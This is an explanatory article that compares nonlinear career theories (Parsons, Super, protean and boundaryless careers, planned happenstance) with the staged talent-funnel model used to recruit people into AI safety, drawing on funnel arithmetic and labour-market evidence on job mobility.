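# Nonlinear Career Theories as Alternatives to Staged Talent Funnels in AI Safety

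## What a talent funnel is, and the stage theories of careers

A talent funnel, or pipeline, is a model of recruitment as a fixed series of stages, in which some people at each stage move on to the next and the rest drop out. Organisations that bring people into AI safety often plan around a funnel in which a person hears about the problem, takes a course, wins a fellowship and gets a job. Since the 1970s, researchers have developed nonlinear theories of careers in opposition to older theories in which careers follow an order. The nonlinear theories hold that working lives seldom do, and that chance, acquaintances and sideways moves explain much of where people end up.

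AI safety is the field that tries to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this simple definition doesn't fit well with how many of the field's own researchers and organisations talk, so the field's boundaries are disputed. The field is small but growing fast. A few dozen people worked full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) describes the main kinds of job. Technical researchers study AI models and ways of making them safe. Policy and governance staff do legal research, lobby, or write the internal rules of AI companies. Operations staff handle contracts, pay and hiring, while fieldbuilders recruit and train everybody else. Other people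 found and lead organisations, and perhaps 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide fund them.

Much of the recruiting grew out of effective altruism, which the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Press kit* describes as both a research field that looks for the most pressing problems and the best solutions to them, and a movement of people who try to act on the findings. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) calls its ideas foundational to AI safety and counts career advising among the practices that hold the community together. In 2023 Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, asked people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four biggest influences on their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) reports that, of 329 respondents, 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours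 and 12% named effective altruism conferences. Coefficient Giving funds all three, and its survey left out people who went to the same groups and conferences and then did something else.

### The funnel sum

Funnels differ in how many stages they have, but the arithmetic is the same. The Centre for Effective Altruism has had its own funnel model. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* (2026) uses four stages (discovering AI safety, starting to care about it, gaining skills, and choosing a job) and lists the "leaks" at each.

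Take an invented course with 1,000 people on it. Suppose 20% of them enter a fellowship, and 30% of those fellows get a job. Each percentage is a conversion rate, meaning the share of people at one stage who reach the next. The number of hires is

1,000 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 60.

Both steps in this example are gates. A gate is a step, such as an application round, that admits some people and turns away the rest. Some steps in a funnel aren't gates, since people can, for example, start to care about AI safety without anyone's approval.

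Raising the first rate by half, from 20% to 30%, gives 300 fellows and 90 hires. Raising the second rate by half instead, from 30% to 45%, gives 200 fellows and also 90 hires. Because the rates multiply, the same proportional improvement at any stage produces the same number of hires.

So planners can't find a bottleneck by multiplication alone. They also have to consider how much each rate could improve and what that would cost. The lower rate usually has more room for improvement. There would be 300 hires if every student became a fellow, but only 200 if every fellow got a job. Cost can favor the other rate. Getting to 90 hires by turning more students into fellows takes 100 more fellowship places. If a place costs $20,000 (also invented), the 30 extra hires cost $2 million, or about $67,000 each. Getting 30 more of the existing fellows into jobs is the better buy if it costs less than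 that per hire.

Data on real conversion rates are patchier. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, traced the 342 people on its 2022 alignment course. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* estimates that 18 of them already worked on AI safety when they joined, and 123 did by the 2024 count. That is a net gain of 105, but without a comparison group it is unclear how many would have entered the field anyway. 80,000 Hours deals with the same problem by guessing the courses' effect. Of the more than 7,000 people BlueDot has reached, nearly 1,000 now have full-time jobs in the field. If the courses made each of them only about 10% more likely to join, BlueDot can take credit for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers, but that estimate rises or falls in proportion to the assumed 10%.

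The same thinking guides decisions about where to add capacity. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, even though many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Experienced researchers who could supervise those fellows are much scarcer. The paper concludes that another research programme would still be worth having if it drew on more senior people or trained people for jobs that are still hard to fill.

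### What the sum takes for granted

The calculation depends on people going through the stages in a fixed order. Plenty of advice in the field assumes the same order. A commenter on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* (2025) describes the expected route as an introductory course, then applications to the competitive paid fellowships, then the less competitive programmes. But a commenter on *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* went through the stages in roughly the reverse order. This person, a mid-career generalist at a grantmaker outside the field, saw a Coefficient Giving job advert on LinkedIn, applied, and was rejected. The applicant started reading seriously and completed a BlueDot course only after that, using links from a college classmate on the staff. In a funnel model, this person would count as a loss at the last stage. This is a single case, so it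 doesn't show how common the pattern is.

The sum also allows for movement in only one direction. The same overview criticises "fellowship hopping", where someone takes one fellowship after another without getting a job. Hopping delays hires and distorts the rates. If 50 of the 200 fellowship places in the invented example went to people on their second fellowship, there would be 150 different fellows, and the 60 hires would be 40% of them, not 30%. The sum also leaves out lateral moves, which are changes of job, field or employer that are not a step up an established ladder. For example, a security engineer whom an AI safety organisation hires straight from a bank would not have been among the 1,000.

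The funnel calculation also assumes that conversion rates stay the same. In the example, training 300 fellows instead of 200 produces 90 hires only if employers have room for 90. If they have only 60 jobs to fill, they still hire 60, and the second conversion rate drops from 30% to 20%. Rates can also differ between intakes. A little over a third of BlueDot's 2022 students were working in the field by 2024, compared with roughly one in seven of everyone the organisation has reached, although many of the latter have had less time to find a job and may have taken a different course.

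Finally, anyone who fails to pass a stage drops out of the calculation permanently. Of the four assumptions, this one may cause the largest error, because so many people are dropped. In the example, 800 people never enter a fellowship. If 5% of them later entered the field by another route, that would add 40 hires, two-thirds as many as the funnel produces. A planner can add side entrances and return loops, but each needs its own rate, and those rates are harder to get because programmes keep better records of the people they admit than of the people they turn down.

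### Parsons: matching the person to the occupation

The idea that a career should follow a plan is much older than the funnel. Career counselors in North America usually trace their field to Frank Parsons, who directed a Vocation Bureau in Boston. In his posthumous book *Choosing a Vocation*, Parsons (1909) wanted to fix the haphazard way most people started their working lives. He wrote that boys mostly drift into work "by chance, proximity, or uninformed selection", and he blamed this drift for inefficiency, wasted training and high turnover.

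His remedy had three parts. Young people needed to understand themselves clearly, including their aptitudes, interests, resources and limitations. They also needed to know what different lines of work required and offered, and to apply what he called "true reasoning" to how the two sets of facts fitted together.

An applicant talked to a counsellor for at least fifteen minutes, took away a long list of written questions, and came back for an interview about family, education, reading and experience. The counsellor might test memory or reaction times where they seemed to matter. Slow reactions to sound, for instance, counted somewhat against becoming a stenographer, though Parsons warned that such signs were "only straws". The Bureau also kept lists of industries and training courses, along with census figures on which trades were growing. The applicant made the final choice.

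This is a theory of one decision, the one between school and work, and it has no stages beyond that. In *Choosing a Vocation*, a 2008 review of the book, Briddick credits E. G. Williamson with turning Parsons's ideas into one of the first theories of counselling. John Holland later built on these ideas by sorting people into six personality types, each suited to its own sort of workplace. Like a funnel, the matching approach assumes that someone can judge fit in advance, though Parsons left that judgement to the young person, with help, while a fellowship's selection panel makes it on the programme's behalf.

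*The uncertain story of career development* (Bright, 2016) cites a correlation of 0.4 between people's biographical data and their later job performance, which is towards the upper end of such results. That correlation accounts for only 16% of the variation in performance. Bright sees this as undermining prediction, and it does for a single client deciding what to do with their life. But a programme choosing 30 people out of 1,000 would still do much better with a 0.4 correlation than with a lottery. In *Foundations of Career Theory*, Read criticises Parsons for making no allowance for barriers of class, race, money and gender, or for the ways people change as they get older.

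Parsons's own career was a poor example of his method. Briddick lists him as an engineer, labourer, schoolteacher, attorney, professor, economist, political scientist and social reformer. Bright, who helped create the chaos theory of careers and so has a stake in the question, reads Parsons as someone who recognised complexity and change early. There is some support for this, since Parsons did say that workers need broad knowledge to be safe against changes in industry. But Bright also credits him with discovering adaptability, because Parsons remarked that the question of "adaptation" outranks all others. That looks like a misreading, since "adaptation" in Parsons's opening chapter means fit. His example is the folly of hitching a cow to a carriage and keeping a horse for milk.

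### Super's life stages

Donald Super, an American psychologist, added the element of time. He worked on his theory from the 1950s to the 1990s, building on an earlier one by Eli Ginzberg, according to Tahatū's *Donald Super’s life-span, life-space theory*. In Super's theory, people keep developing an idea of who they are and try to live it out partly through work. This development has five stages, each with its own tasks. The ages and tasks below follow two summaries from New Zealand's careers service, Careers New Zealand, titled *Super's theory* and *Spotlight on Super’s self-concept theory*.

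| Stage | Ages | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Birth to 14 | Form a picture of oneself and some first ideas about work |
| Exploration | 15 to 24 | Try things out in classes, hobbies and work experience; make a tentative choice and train for it |
| Establishment | 25 to 44 | Get a job in the chosen field, build skills and working relationships, look for ways to advance |
| Maintenance | 45 to 64 | Keep skills current and adjust to hold or improve one's position |
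| Decline (later "disengagement") | 65 and over | Reduce one's output and prepare for retirement |

Some textbooks show a sixth stage, "advancement". Read, who includes it, notes that it was not in Super's original scheme.

Super first thought of the stages as a single life cycle, but he later loosened the theory. He separated age from what he called vocational maturity, and he allowed that people go through the stages again when they change careers. For example, a 45-year-old lawyer who moves into AI policy goes back to exploring and then has to get established a second time. Critics often treat the theory as being as rigid as a funnel, but the later version fixes only the order of the stages within each cycle.

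Super's view of chance seems to have softened as well. In 1957, as Bright quotes him, he wrote that "Given sufficient knowledge, there is no such thing as chance." He argued that even a brick falling on someone's head was predictable, in the sense that one can know how often it happens in a population. By 1980, in a definition that Read quotes, he listed chance among the factors that shape a career.

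Bright's answer to the brick example is that a population rate is no use to an individual, and career counsellors see individuals, for whom the uncertainty is real. That is right for counselling, but Bright concedes that insurers manage well enough with population rates, and someone planning a funnel is in much the same position as an insurer. A planner may be unable to say which of 200 fellows will get a job and still safely predict that about 60 will. Showing that individual careers are unpredictable is therefore not enough to refute the funnel calculation. A critic has to show that the rates themselves are unstable, or that a large share of the people who end up in the field never went through the stages.

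### Choosing work and moving between jobs

Parsons and Super both belong to vocational psychology, which studies how people choose work and come to see themselves in it. Organisational career studies is a separate line of research on how people move between jobs, inside one employer or across several. In its classic definition, given by the sociologist Harold Wilensky in 1960, a career is a succession of related jobs, ranked by prestige, that people move through in an ordered and predictable way.

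Wilensky's ladder resembles the talent funnel more closely than Super's stages do. Super's stages describe what a person is working out, and somebody can be exploring at any point in a funnel, including after being hired. The ladder and the funnel both describe positions, and both treat progress as moving to the next one. A lateral move on a ladder therefore doesn't count as progress. Bright quotes the career researchers Wendy Patton and Mary McMahon, who found that the literature still equated success with vertical movement and referred to "backward" moves.

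Bright doubts that the ladder was ever typical and says that evidence for it is "curiously lacking". His own evidence is weaker than this suggests, because it relies on studies of the 1980s, when large companies cut layers of white-collar managers and removed many of the rungs. Such cuts suggest that ladders did exist and were disappearing. Organisational researchers had already begun to describe careers without a ladder in 1976, starting with the protean career, which people direct by their own values rather than an employer's.

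## Protean and boundaryless careers, from 1976 to the tests of the 2020s

### Hall's protean career

The American career researcher Douglas Hall introduced the protean career in a 1976 book and named it after Proteus, the Greek god who could change his shape. In *Reassessing the Protean Career Concept*, Gubler, Arnold and Coombs quote his definition of it as "a process which the person, not the organization, is managing". The person's choices and search for fulfilment unify the career, which they may redirect whenever their needs change. A move that looks sideways or backward on Wilensky's ladder can therefore be progress if it brings the person closer to something they want.

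In 1996 Hall wrote that "the path with a heart" had replaced the path to the top. Older research had measured success by pay rises and promotions, but Hall and Philip Mirvis measured it by pride in having done one's personal best, which they called psychological success. They also replaced Super's long stages with a series of learning cycles, each lasting a few years. A statistician, for example, might take four years to get good at running clinical trials and then start again as a beginner in another field. In 2002 Hall suggested that workers and employers might both do best if the worker was loyal as well as protean.

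Hall thought a protean career required both adaptability and identity. He called them metacompetencies because they help a person acquire other abilities. Adaptability is being able and willing to change when circumstances do. Identity is knowing oneself well enough to tell which changes are worth making.

By 2004 Hall was describing the protean attitude along two dimensions. Self-direction means taking charge of one's own career, and being values-driven means choosing and judging it by one's own standards. In 2006 he and Jon Briscoe combined these dimensions to define four types of people. Protean people are both self-directed and values-driven, while dependent people are neither. Reactive people actively manage their careers but have no values to guide them. Rigid people have firm values but wait for someone else to manage their careers.

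The same year, Briscoe, Hall and Frautschy DeMuth published the questionnaire that most later studies use. It has 14 items, eight on self-direction and six on values. Gubler and colleagues point out that it omits both metacompetencies, so a person who adapts poorly can still get a high score. Most respondents have been American managers or business students, although researchers have also studied the protean attitude in Navy admirals, artists and bus drivers.

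A bigger problem is that the questionnaire measures what people want, not what they do. Hall's theory is about the shape of careers, but of the 78 texts Gubler and colleagues reviewed, only one studied whether people's actual career paths were protean. Most of the others related the attitude to other things people reported. People with a more protean attitude tend to be more satisfied with their careers, but the results on pay are mixed. Most of these studies questioned people only once, so satisfaction may come first, with people feeling more in charge of their careers when they are going well.

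### The boundaryless career

Michael Arthur and Robert DeFillippi asked where a career goes, rather than who directs it, as Hall had. In August 1993 they convened a symposium on "The Boundaryless Career" at the Academy of Management's annual meeting in Atlanta, whose theme was the boundaryless organisation. Jack Welch had popularised that idea as head of General Electric, where he wanted employees to go anywhere and talk to anyone necessary to get things done. Arthur and DeFillippi thought that people might run their own careers in the same spirit. A special issue of a journal followed in 1994, with an introduction by Arthur, and in 1996 Arthur and Denise Rousseau edited a book.

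DeFillippi and Arthur defined a boundaryless career as a series of job opportunities that takes a person beyond any one workplace. Arthur and Rousseau listed six meanings of the term, and changing employers is only one of them. A career could also be boundaryless because people outside the present employer vouch for the person's worth, as happens with academics, or because outside contacts keep it going, as happens with estate agents. It could break with the usual ladder of reporting lines and promotions. The person could turn down an opportunity for family reasons, or could see their future as boundaryless whatever the actual constraints. These last two meanings may apply even to someone who has worked in the same office for thirty years.

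If an employer no longer looks after a person's career, the person needs resources they can take with them. DeFillippi and Arthur named three kinds of career knowledge. Knowing why covers a person's motives and sense of who they are, knowing how covers what they are able to do, and knowing whom covers their contacts and reputation.

AnnaLee Saxenian's chapter on Silicon Valley in the 1996 book shows how these resources can work together. Engineers there changed employers often, and many could do so without moving house because similar firms were nearby. They kept in touch with former colleagues and tended to feel more loyal to their technology than to any one company. Suppose a chip designer's project ends, and a former colleague at another firm mentions that it is stuck on a problem the designer has already solved. The designer joins for two years, learns how the new firm tests its chips,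 and meets a dozen more people, one of whom later starts a company and needs a head of testing. Each job supplies the skills and contacts for the next, and the designer never climbs a career ladder built by an employer. Candace Jones's chapter in the same book describes a more extreme example, film crews, which form for one production and then break up.

How much people gain from changing employers depends heavily on where they work. Hugh Gunz, Martin Evans and Michael Jalland argued in 2000 that people in Canadian biotechnology had less to gain from moving than people in Silicon Valley. Their industry had fewer firms close together, looser connections between them, and longer projects. A person who leaves halfway through a long project has little to show for it, and there may be no other suitable employer in town. *Career Boundarylessness and Career Success*, a 2019 review by Guan, Arthur,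 Khapova, Hall and Lord, uses this comparison to argue that the structure of an industry limits even the most enterprising people. Arthur, an originator of the boundaryless career, therefore accepts this limit.

Employers may gain from career knowledge too. Chen Fleisher, Svetlana Khapova and Paul Jansen followed Dutch graduates for 18 months. Those who knew more people contributed more to their employer's outside connections, and those with more skills contributed more to what it could do. These links were stronger among graduates who were satisfied with their careers.

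### Movement in fact and in the mind

By 2006, researchers were clearly using one word for two kinds of mobility, and Sherry Sullivan and Arthur separated them. Physical mobility is actual movement between jobs, employers, occupations, industries or places. Psychological mobility is a person's readiness to move, which includes both wanting to and feeling able to. Sullivan and Arthur treated each as a matter of degree and made them the two axes of a grid, whose four corners combine high or low levels of each.

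| | Seldom moves | Often moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Little readiness to move** | A civil servant who expects to retire from the department they joined at 22 | An agency nurse who works in five hospitals a year and wants a permanent post |
| **Great readiness to move** | A professor who has had one employer for 30 years and works with laboratories on three continents | A film editor who goes from one production to the next and likes it that way |

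The agency nurse is a difficult case for the theory. Counting job changes puts the nurse in the same category as the film editor, even though the editor chose to move from job to job and the nurse had little choice.

Most researchers assess readiness to move with a two-part questionnaire. One part measures what its designers call a boundaryless mindset, a liking for work with people outside one's own organisation. The other measures mobility preference, a wish to change employers. The professor in the table would score high on boundaryless mindset and low on mobility preference.

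The mindset items are easy to confuse with Hall's items on self-direction. *Who Wants to Be an Intrapreneur?*, a study of employees who want to start ventures inside their own companies, almost certainly swaps the labels on its sample items. It lists "Overall, I want a very independent, self-directed career" under boundaryless mindset, and enjoying projects with people from many companies under protean attitude. Still, people's answers fell into two groups, and a model with two separate attitudes fitted the data much better than a model with one.

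Gubler, Arnold and Coombs also tried to cover more of Arthur and Rousseau's six meanings. They asked information technology professionals in Europe about changing employer, changing occupation, moving to another area, working beyond the organisation, and turning down opportunities for personal reasons. *Beyond the duality between bounded and boundaryless careers* (Guest and Rodrigues, 2014) describes the three groups that emerged. "Work-life balancers" would cross most boundaries for a job that did not interfere with their private lives. "Careerists" would relocate and put work first. The "stay puts" wanted to remain in their area, occupation and organisation. Guest and Rodrigues were struck by how seldom people in the sample had changed employers, since one would expect IT workers to be among the most mobile people in the economy.

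### Five criticisms and two replies

In *Boundaryless Careers: Bringing Back Boundaries* (2012), Kerr Inkson, Hugh Gunz and two colleagues collected five criticisms of the theory.

Inkson and colleagues first objected to the label "boundaryless", because people who change employers or occupations are crossing boundaries that still exist. Employers maintain some of these boundaries. In a 2005 British study, Zella King and colleagues found that IT candidates who had worked for more employers, or in more industries, were less likely to be shortlisted for permanent jobs. Inkson and colleagues also criticized the term's loose definition. It has six meanings, so two studies of boundaryless careers can have nothing in common, and in practice most researchers have resorted to counting changes of employer.

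Third, they objected that the theory puts too much weight on people's power to shape their own careers. Class, sex, race, qualifications and the law all affect who can move and where to. Fourth, they said that writers on the subject treated the boundaryless career as the way people now work and ought to work. That makes people who want a steady job look old-fashioned, and it makes losing one look like an opportunity. Last, they said there was little evidence that boundaryless careers had become dominant.

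In 2010, Svenja Tams and Arthur had already replied to an earlier form of the complaint about agency. They argued that agency in a career isn't the same as independence, because people build careers by engaging with others and with institutions. A good account of agency therefore has to include the people and rules that a person depends on. This correction is sensible and fits the emphasis on knowing whom, but it doesn't help the agency nurse, who depends on people who offer only short contracts.

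Arthur (2014) gave a more general answer in *The boundaryless career at 20*. According to Guest and Rodrigues, who edited the journal issue in which it appeared, Arthur accepted that research had focused too narrowly on changes of employer. He presented the boundaryless career as the antithesis of the organisational career and called for a synthesis of the two. He argued that the concept was broad and close to the ordinary definition of a career as a sequence of work experiences over time. He thought researchers would probably be able to drop both adjectives eventually and just talk about careers.

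That partly answers the complaint about the label, but it makes the complaint about definitions worse. If nearly any sequence of work experiences counts as a boundaryless career, no data could show whether such careers have become more common. Baruch, Guttormsen and colleagues (2025), in *Careers and labor-market stability vs. dynamisms*, make the more practical suggestion of counting how many boundaries people cross instead of classifying careers as boundaryless.

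Much of the disagreement comes from conflating three claims: that these careers exist, that they have become normal, and that they are good for the people who have them. Nobody seriously disputes the first, which Saxenian's engineers and Jones's film crews are enough to establish. The second matters more for challenging a talent funnel, because a funnel can still work if a few people's careers don't follow it, but not if most people's don't.

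### Have such careers become normal?

Ricardo Rodrigues and David Guest used research from labour economics to examine whether the traditional career had collapsed. If it had, workers should be spending less time with each employer. Economists track this as job tenure, the length of time a worker has been continuously with their present employer. Their 2010 paper, *Have careers become boundaryless?*, concludes that the research on job stability doesn't support the idea of a collapse.

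Later work on Europe mostly supports them. *Job tenure in Western Europe, 1993–2021* (Goulart and Oesch, 2024) covers employees aged 25 to 64 in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and the UK. In the larger of its two surveys, average tenure was 10.9 years in 1993 and 11.1 years in 2021. In the smaller one, it was 11.2 years in both 1995 and 2021. About half of the employees had been with the same employer for ten years or more, and that share hardly changed. The sample leaves out the self-employed, people under 25 and anyone working less than 20 hours a week, so it will miss some of the most mobile workers.

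Average tenure held steady partly because European workforces have got older, and older workers have had more time to build up tenure. When Goulart and Oesch compared workers of the same age, tenure was shorter in the early 2020s than in the early 1990s. An earlier study of the same European survey, which they cite, found opposite trends for men and women. Men's average tenure fell from 11.1 to 10.7 years between 1995 and 2020, while women's rose from 9.2 to 9.9 years, largely because having children interrupted fewer women's jobs. These findings give some support to the idea that careers have become less settled, particularly for men, but tenure has changed by months rather than years over a generation.

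In the United States, the trend in job length depends on the starting year. In *Not so fast*, Stevens (2008) found that the longest job men had held by the end of their careers averaged about 22 years, both for those finishing in 1969 and for those finishing in 2004. Starting from 1975 or 1980 instead, she found a decline of two to four years. St-Denis and Hollister describe a lasting disconnect between theorists who predict more fragmented careers and statisticians who, in many studies of rich countries, find no overall rise in job instability.

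Tenure is an imperfect test because it rises in recessions, when firms hire less and fewer people risk leaving their jobs, so a long average tenure may reflect fear rather than security. It also doesn't capture moves within a firm or whether people who changed employers also changed occupations.

Baruch and colleagues could see most of these moves. They used Bulgarian tax records for 3,132,434 workers from 2009 to 2019, with an average of about seven years of data per worker, and checked whether each worker's employer, industry or job had changed. They counted a job change only when a worker moved between the few broad occupational groups in the international classification, such as managers or professionals. A programmer who became a statistician would therefore not count as changing jobs. An engineer promoted to management by the same employer would, so the paper's boundary crossings include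 some ordinary promotions.

Only 26.7% of the workers crossed no boundary. The largest group, 34.8%, had changed job, employer and industry at some point, and another 13.3% had changed employer and industry but not job. Baruch and colleagues present this as a definitive answer to the debate about how mobile careers are. It is a lot of movement, and because the data cover a whole country, it can't be explained by a sample of unusually mobile people such as MBA graduates.

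But counting moves over several years makes a workforce look more mobile than it does in any single year. From one year to the next, 74% of the same workers changed nothing, excluding those in their first year of data. If everyone had a 74% chance of staying put each year, about 16% (0.74⁶) would still be in the same place after six years. So most people can move within a decade even when three-quarters stay put in any given year. This is partly why the Bulgarian figures don't contradict the European ones. The Bulgarian study counts everyone who ever moved, while an average of current tenure gives a lot of weight to people who have stayed for twenty or thirty years.

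The study also can't show that careers have *become* boundaryless, since it has no figures from before 2009. Baruch and colleagues found more crossings among younger workers and took that as a sign of a generational shift. But young people have generally changed jobs more than their elders, and eleven years of data can't separate the effect of being born in the 1980s from that of being in one's twenties or thirties. The yearly figures are somewhat better evidence of a trend. Moves to both a new employer and a new industry became more common over the period, although changes of just one kind did not.

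The traditional career may not have been the norm either, which supports Bright's suspicion that the ladder was never typical. Goulart and Oesch cite British figures on people born between 1947 and 1952 who were still working at 55. Only a third of the men and less than a fifth of the women had been in their jobs for more than 20 years. Long careers with one employer were more common among educated, native-born men than among everyone else. Both the traditional career and the boundaryless one seem to describe a minority that writers mistook for the whole workforce.

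For a recruiter, the time horizon matters more than what a career is called. Most experienced people in other fields won't move in any one year, but over a decade a large share will, and in Bulgaria nearly half changed both employer and industry. A plan that counts only this year's students and applicants omits nearly all of those people. But the Bulgarian figures cover moves between all industries, so they don't show how many people would move into a small research field.

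### What people want from their careers

Many workers have not taken on the attitudes that the two theories describe. Hirschi and Koen (2021), in *Contemporary Career Orientations and Career Self-Management*, cite a 2009 study by Marius Gerber and colleagues in which almost two-thirds of the sample had a traditional orientation, meaning they wanted long tenure and an employer who would help manage their careers. People with an independent orientation, who were happy to change employers often, had the highest employability in the sample, and the traditional group had the lowest.

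Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have since tested whether the attitudes are related to one another as the theories suggest. Kostal and Wiernik (2017), in *A meta-analytic investigation of demographic differences*, combined 74 samples totaling 29,605 people and found that demographic differences in the new attitudes were mostly negligible to small. This counts against the idea that these attitudes belong to one kind of worker.

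In 2019 the same two researchers, Brenton Wiernik and Jack Kostal, published a second meta-analysis to test whether protean and boundaryless attitudes are distinct. They found that self-direction, being values-driven and psychological mobility went together closely enough to count as a single attitude, which they named proactive career orientation. The wish to change employers was not part of it. A person's score on the combined attitude predicted how much they did to manage their career, such as planning and networking, even after allowing for personality and confidence. Hirschi and Koen report that Wiernik and Kostal wanted the new construct to replace the old ones.

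This is compatible with the finding in *Who Wants to Be an Intrapreneur?* that two attitudes fitted the data better than one. People can answer two sets of questions somewhat differently while the same underlying tendency raises their scores on both, much as vocabulary and arithmetic scores are separate but rise and fall together. Two decades of research on the protean attitude and the boundaryless mindset have therefore largely measured one thing, a disposition to take the initiative. Neither questionnaire is evidence that people with this disposition have unusual careers.

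Li, Goering and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the career and job outcomes of contemporary career attitudes*, used a meta-analysis to test whether protean and boundaryless attitudes lead to better career and job outcomes. To explain why earlier findings conflicted, they argued that work today is a blend in which employers still provide training, security and promotion while employees also look after themselves. They therefore expected an attitude to help less the further it departs from that blend towards complete independence from employers. The results generally supported this.

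The evidence suggests that an interest in working beyond one's own organisation helps a career, but that wanting to change employers for its own sake usually doesn't. Marijke Verbruggen found in Belgium that people with this interest, known as a boundaryless mindset, had higher pay and more promotions. People with a strong preference for changing employers had fewer promotions and were less satisfied with their jobs and careers, and their actual moves accounted for part of this. Studies in Spain and Portugal also linked the preference to lower satisfaction, although a small German study of 116 employees linked it to higher salaries.

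### Who gains from moving

The 2019 review by Guan and colleagues is the fullest account of what happens to people who move. It covers 61 studies published from 1994 onwards, 39 of which deal with changes of employer. Across these studies, moving tends to go with higher pay, but the results vary so much that the review's main finding is about who gains and who loses.

Whether people chose to leave makes the largest difference to how they fare after a job change. In studies from the United States, China and several European countries, people who left a job voluntarily generally did better than people who lost one. Some of that gap is to be expected, because people who choose to go often have a better offer in hand, while people who have been laid off must take what they can find. In Germany, even voluntary leavers lost pay if they were unemployed before the next job. Anyone who resigns to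 retrain for a new field runs that risk, and people trying to enter AI safety bear costs of this kind.

Existing advantages also matter. According to *Career Boundarylessness and Career Success*, men gained more than women in most of the studies that compared them, and white managers more than others. People early in their careers gained more than those later on, and permanent employees more than temporary ones. Highly paid workers usually gained more than low-paid ones, though a study of men in Britain and Germany found the opposite. In one American study, people who left good jobs tended to increase their pay and people who left bad jobs lost pay, whether or not they had wanted to leave.

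Among 2,934 Belgians, those who had changed jobs and employers many times earned more than those who had settled with one employer, but the women among them were less satisfied with their careers. Danish researchers who followed workers over time found that those who had changed jobs more often later had more heart disease, strokes, ulcers, depression and alcohol problems. Poor health can also cost people their jobs, so the job changes may not have caused all of these problems. The favourable studies are mostly of managers, executives and MBA graduates, while the health studies are mostly of ordinary workers, which may explain why the literature on boundaryless careers has been so positive.

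The chief executives of the hundred largest American companies had mostly risen steadily inside one firm, so changing employers isn't always the fastest way up. Researchers who move can also lose the benefit of their contacts, or "knowing whom". When early-career economists and management scholars in Germany changed institutions, their output fell, and it fell furthest for those who had left many collaborators behind or had few co-authors at the new institution.

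The Bulgarian study is more positive. Baruch and colleagues found that changing job or employer brought faster wage growth immediately and higher wages in the long run, while changing industry often brought less. The simple correlation between wage growth and having changed job, employer and industry was only 0.08, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The workers who had changed all three had also started on the lowest wages, so they had the most room to rise. Baruch and colleagues controlled for many such differences, including age, sex, occupation and the worker's place in the firm's pay distribution. But tax records don't show who left by choice, which the rest of the literature suggests matters most.

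That gap bears on the charge that the theory hides insecurity. The term "boundaryless career" covers both a consultant who leaves for a better client and a warehouse worker whose contract has run out. *Against boundarylessness* argues that the word has become a code for celebrating flexible careers made possible by the dismantling of traditional institutions, and connects flexibility with precarity, or living without secure work. *Boundaryless careers in the gig economy* tests the idea on people who find work through apps. A courier has no single employer or career ladder, and in principle can leave for other work at any time. But the job is hard to move on from because it offers few chances to build the skills, contacts and reputation that DeFillippi and Arthur thought a boundaryless career depends on. A 2013 study of the United States similarly found that less skilled workers had more opportunities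 than others to change occupation, but mostly ended up in the same social class.

The evidence supports a narrower version of the theory. People with scarce skills, some savings and a good offer can often gain from moving between employers and occupations, especially when they are young. For other people, the same moves may be a sign that something has gone wrong. A scheme that asks people to leave secure jobs on the grounds that careers are now boundaryless puts the risk on them, and will tend to attract those best able to bear it.

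Boundaries can also change over time, a point that neither the theory's supporters nor its early critics emphasised. Belgin Okay-Somerville and Dora Scholarios interviewed British graduates, many of whom had started out in jobs that didn't require a degree. The graduates described barriers such as fierce competition for company training schemes, or degree results too low to get them in. Some had taken a junior job at a good organisation because it was the only way in. They were overqualified and stuck there for a while, but the experience later got them a better job.

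## Planned happenstance: career advice that expects chance, from 1999

Research on boundaryless careers can measure how often people change jobs, but it explains little about why a person came across one job and not another. The reason is often chance. The textbook publisher Macmillan Learning retells how the psychologist Albert Bandura met his wife because two pairs of golfers happened to join up on a course. Bandura later gave a lecture on chance encounters, and a book editor who attended married the woman in the next seat.

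Bandura's 1982 paper *The Psychology of Chance Encounters and Life Paths* argued that chance meetings do a lot to shape people's lives. These meetings still have causes. Golfers who meet by chance each have a reason to be on the course, and only their meeting is accidental. Bandura thought psychology can't predict such meetings but can help predict how much they will matter to the people involved. Bandura's short statement *Fortuity* adds that people have some influence over their luck, because an active life brings more chance encounters, and interests, skills and self-belief help a person make good use of them.

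As a hypothetical example, suppose each professional event a person attends has an independent 10% chance of producing a useful contact. Someone who goes to five events has a 41% chance of making at least one such contact (1 − 0.9⁵), and someone who goes to twenty has an 88% chance, though neither can know in advance which event will produce one.

John Krumboltz, a psychologist at Stanford, came to the role of chance in careers through his work on learning. His social learning theory of career decisions, from the 1970s, lists four influences on a career: genetic endowment, environmental conditions and events, learning experiences, and the skills a person brings to a task. According to *John Krumboltz's Theory (Happenstance Learning Theory)*, an online presentation, counsellors can't change the first two, but they can affect what a client learns next.

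Krumboltz (2015), in *The Purpose of Career Counseling*, describes a learning experience of his own. At 12, he had decided to play first base for the Chicago Cubs. Then his team unexpectedly faced a team of 16-year-olds, and he dropped the plan immediately after their pitcher threw a ball that seemed to be coming straight at his head before it curved over the plate.

### The five skills and the four steps

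In 1999, Kathleen Mitchell, Al Levin and Krumboltz published *Planned Happenstance*, which presents the theory that people can learn to create, notice and use chance events. The paper names five skills for doing so. The examples here are invented.

| Skill | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Exploring new chances to learn | An accountant goes to a public lecture on epidemics |
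| Persistence | Making an effort despite setbacks | She writes to a second researcher after the first ignores her |
| Flexibility | Changing attitudes and circumstances | She considers a job title she had never heard of |
| Optimism | Seeing new opportunities as attainable | She applies although she meets only some of the requirements |
| Risk-taking | Acting when the outcome is uncertain | She takes a six-month contract |

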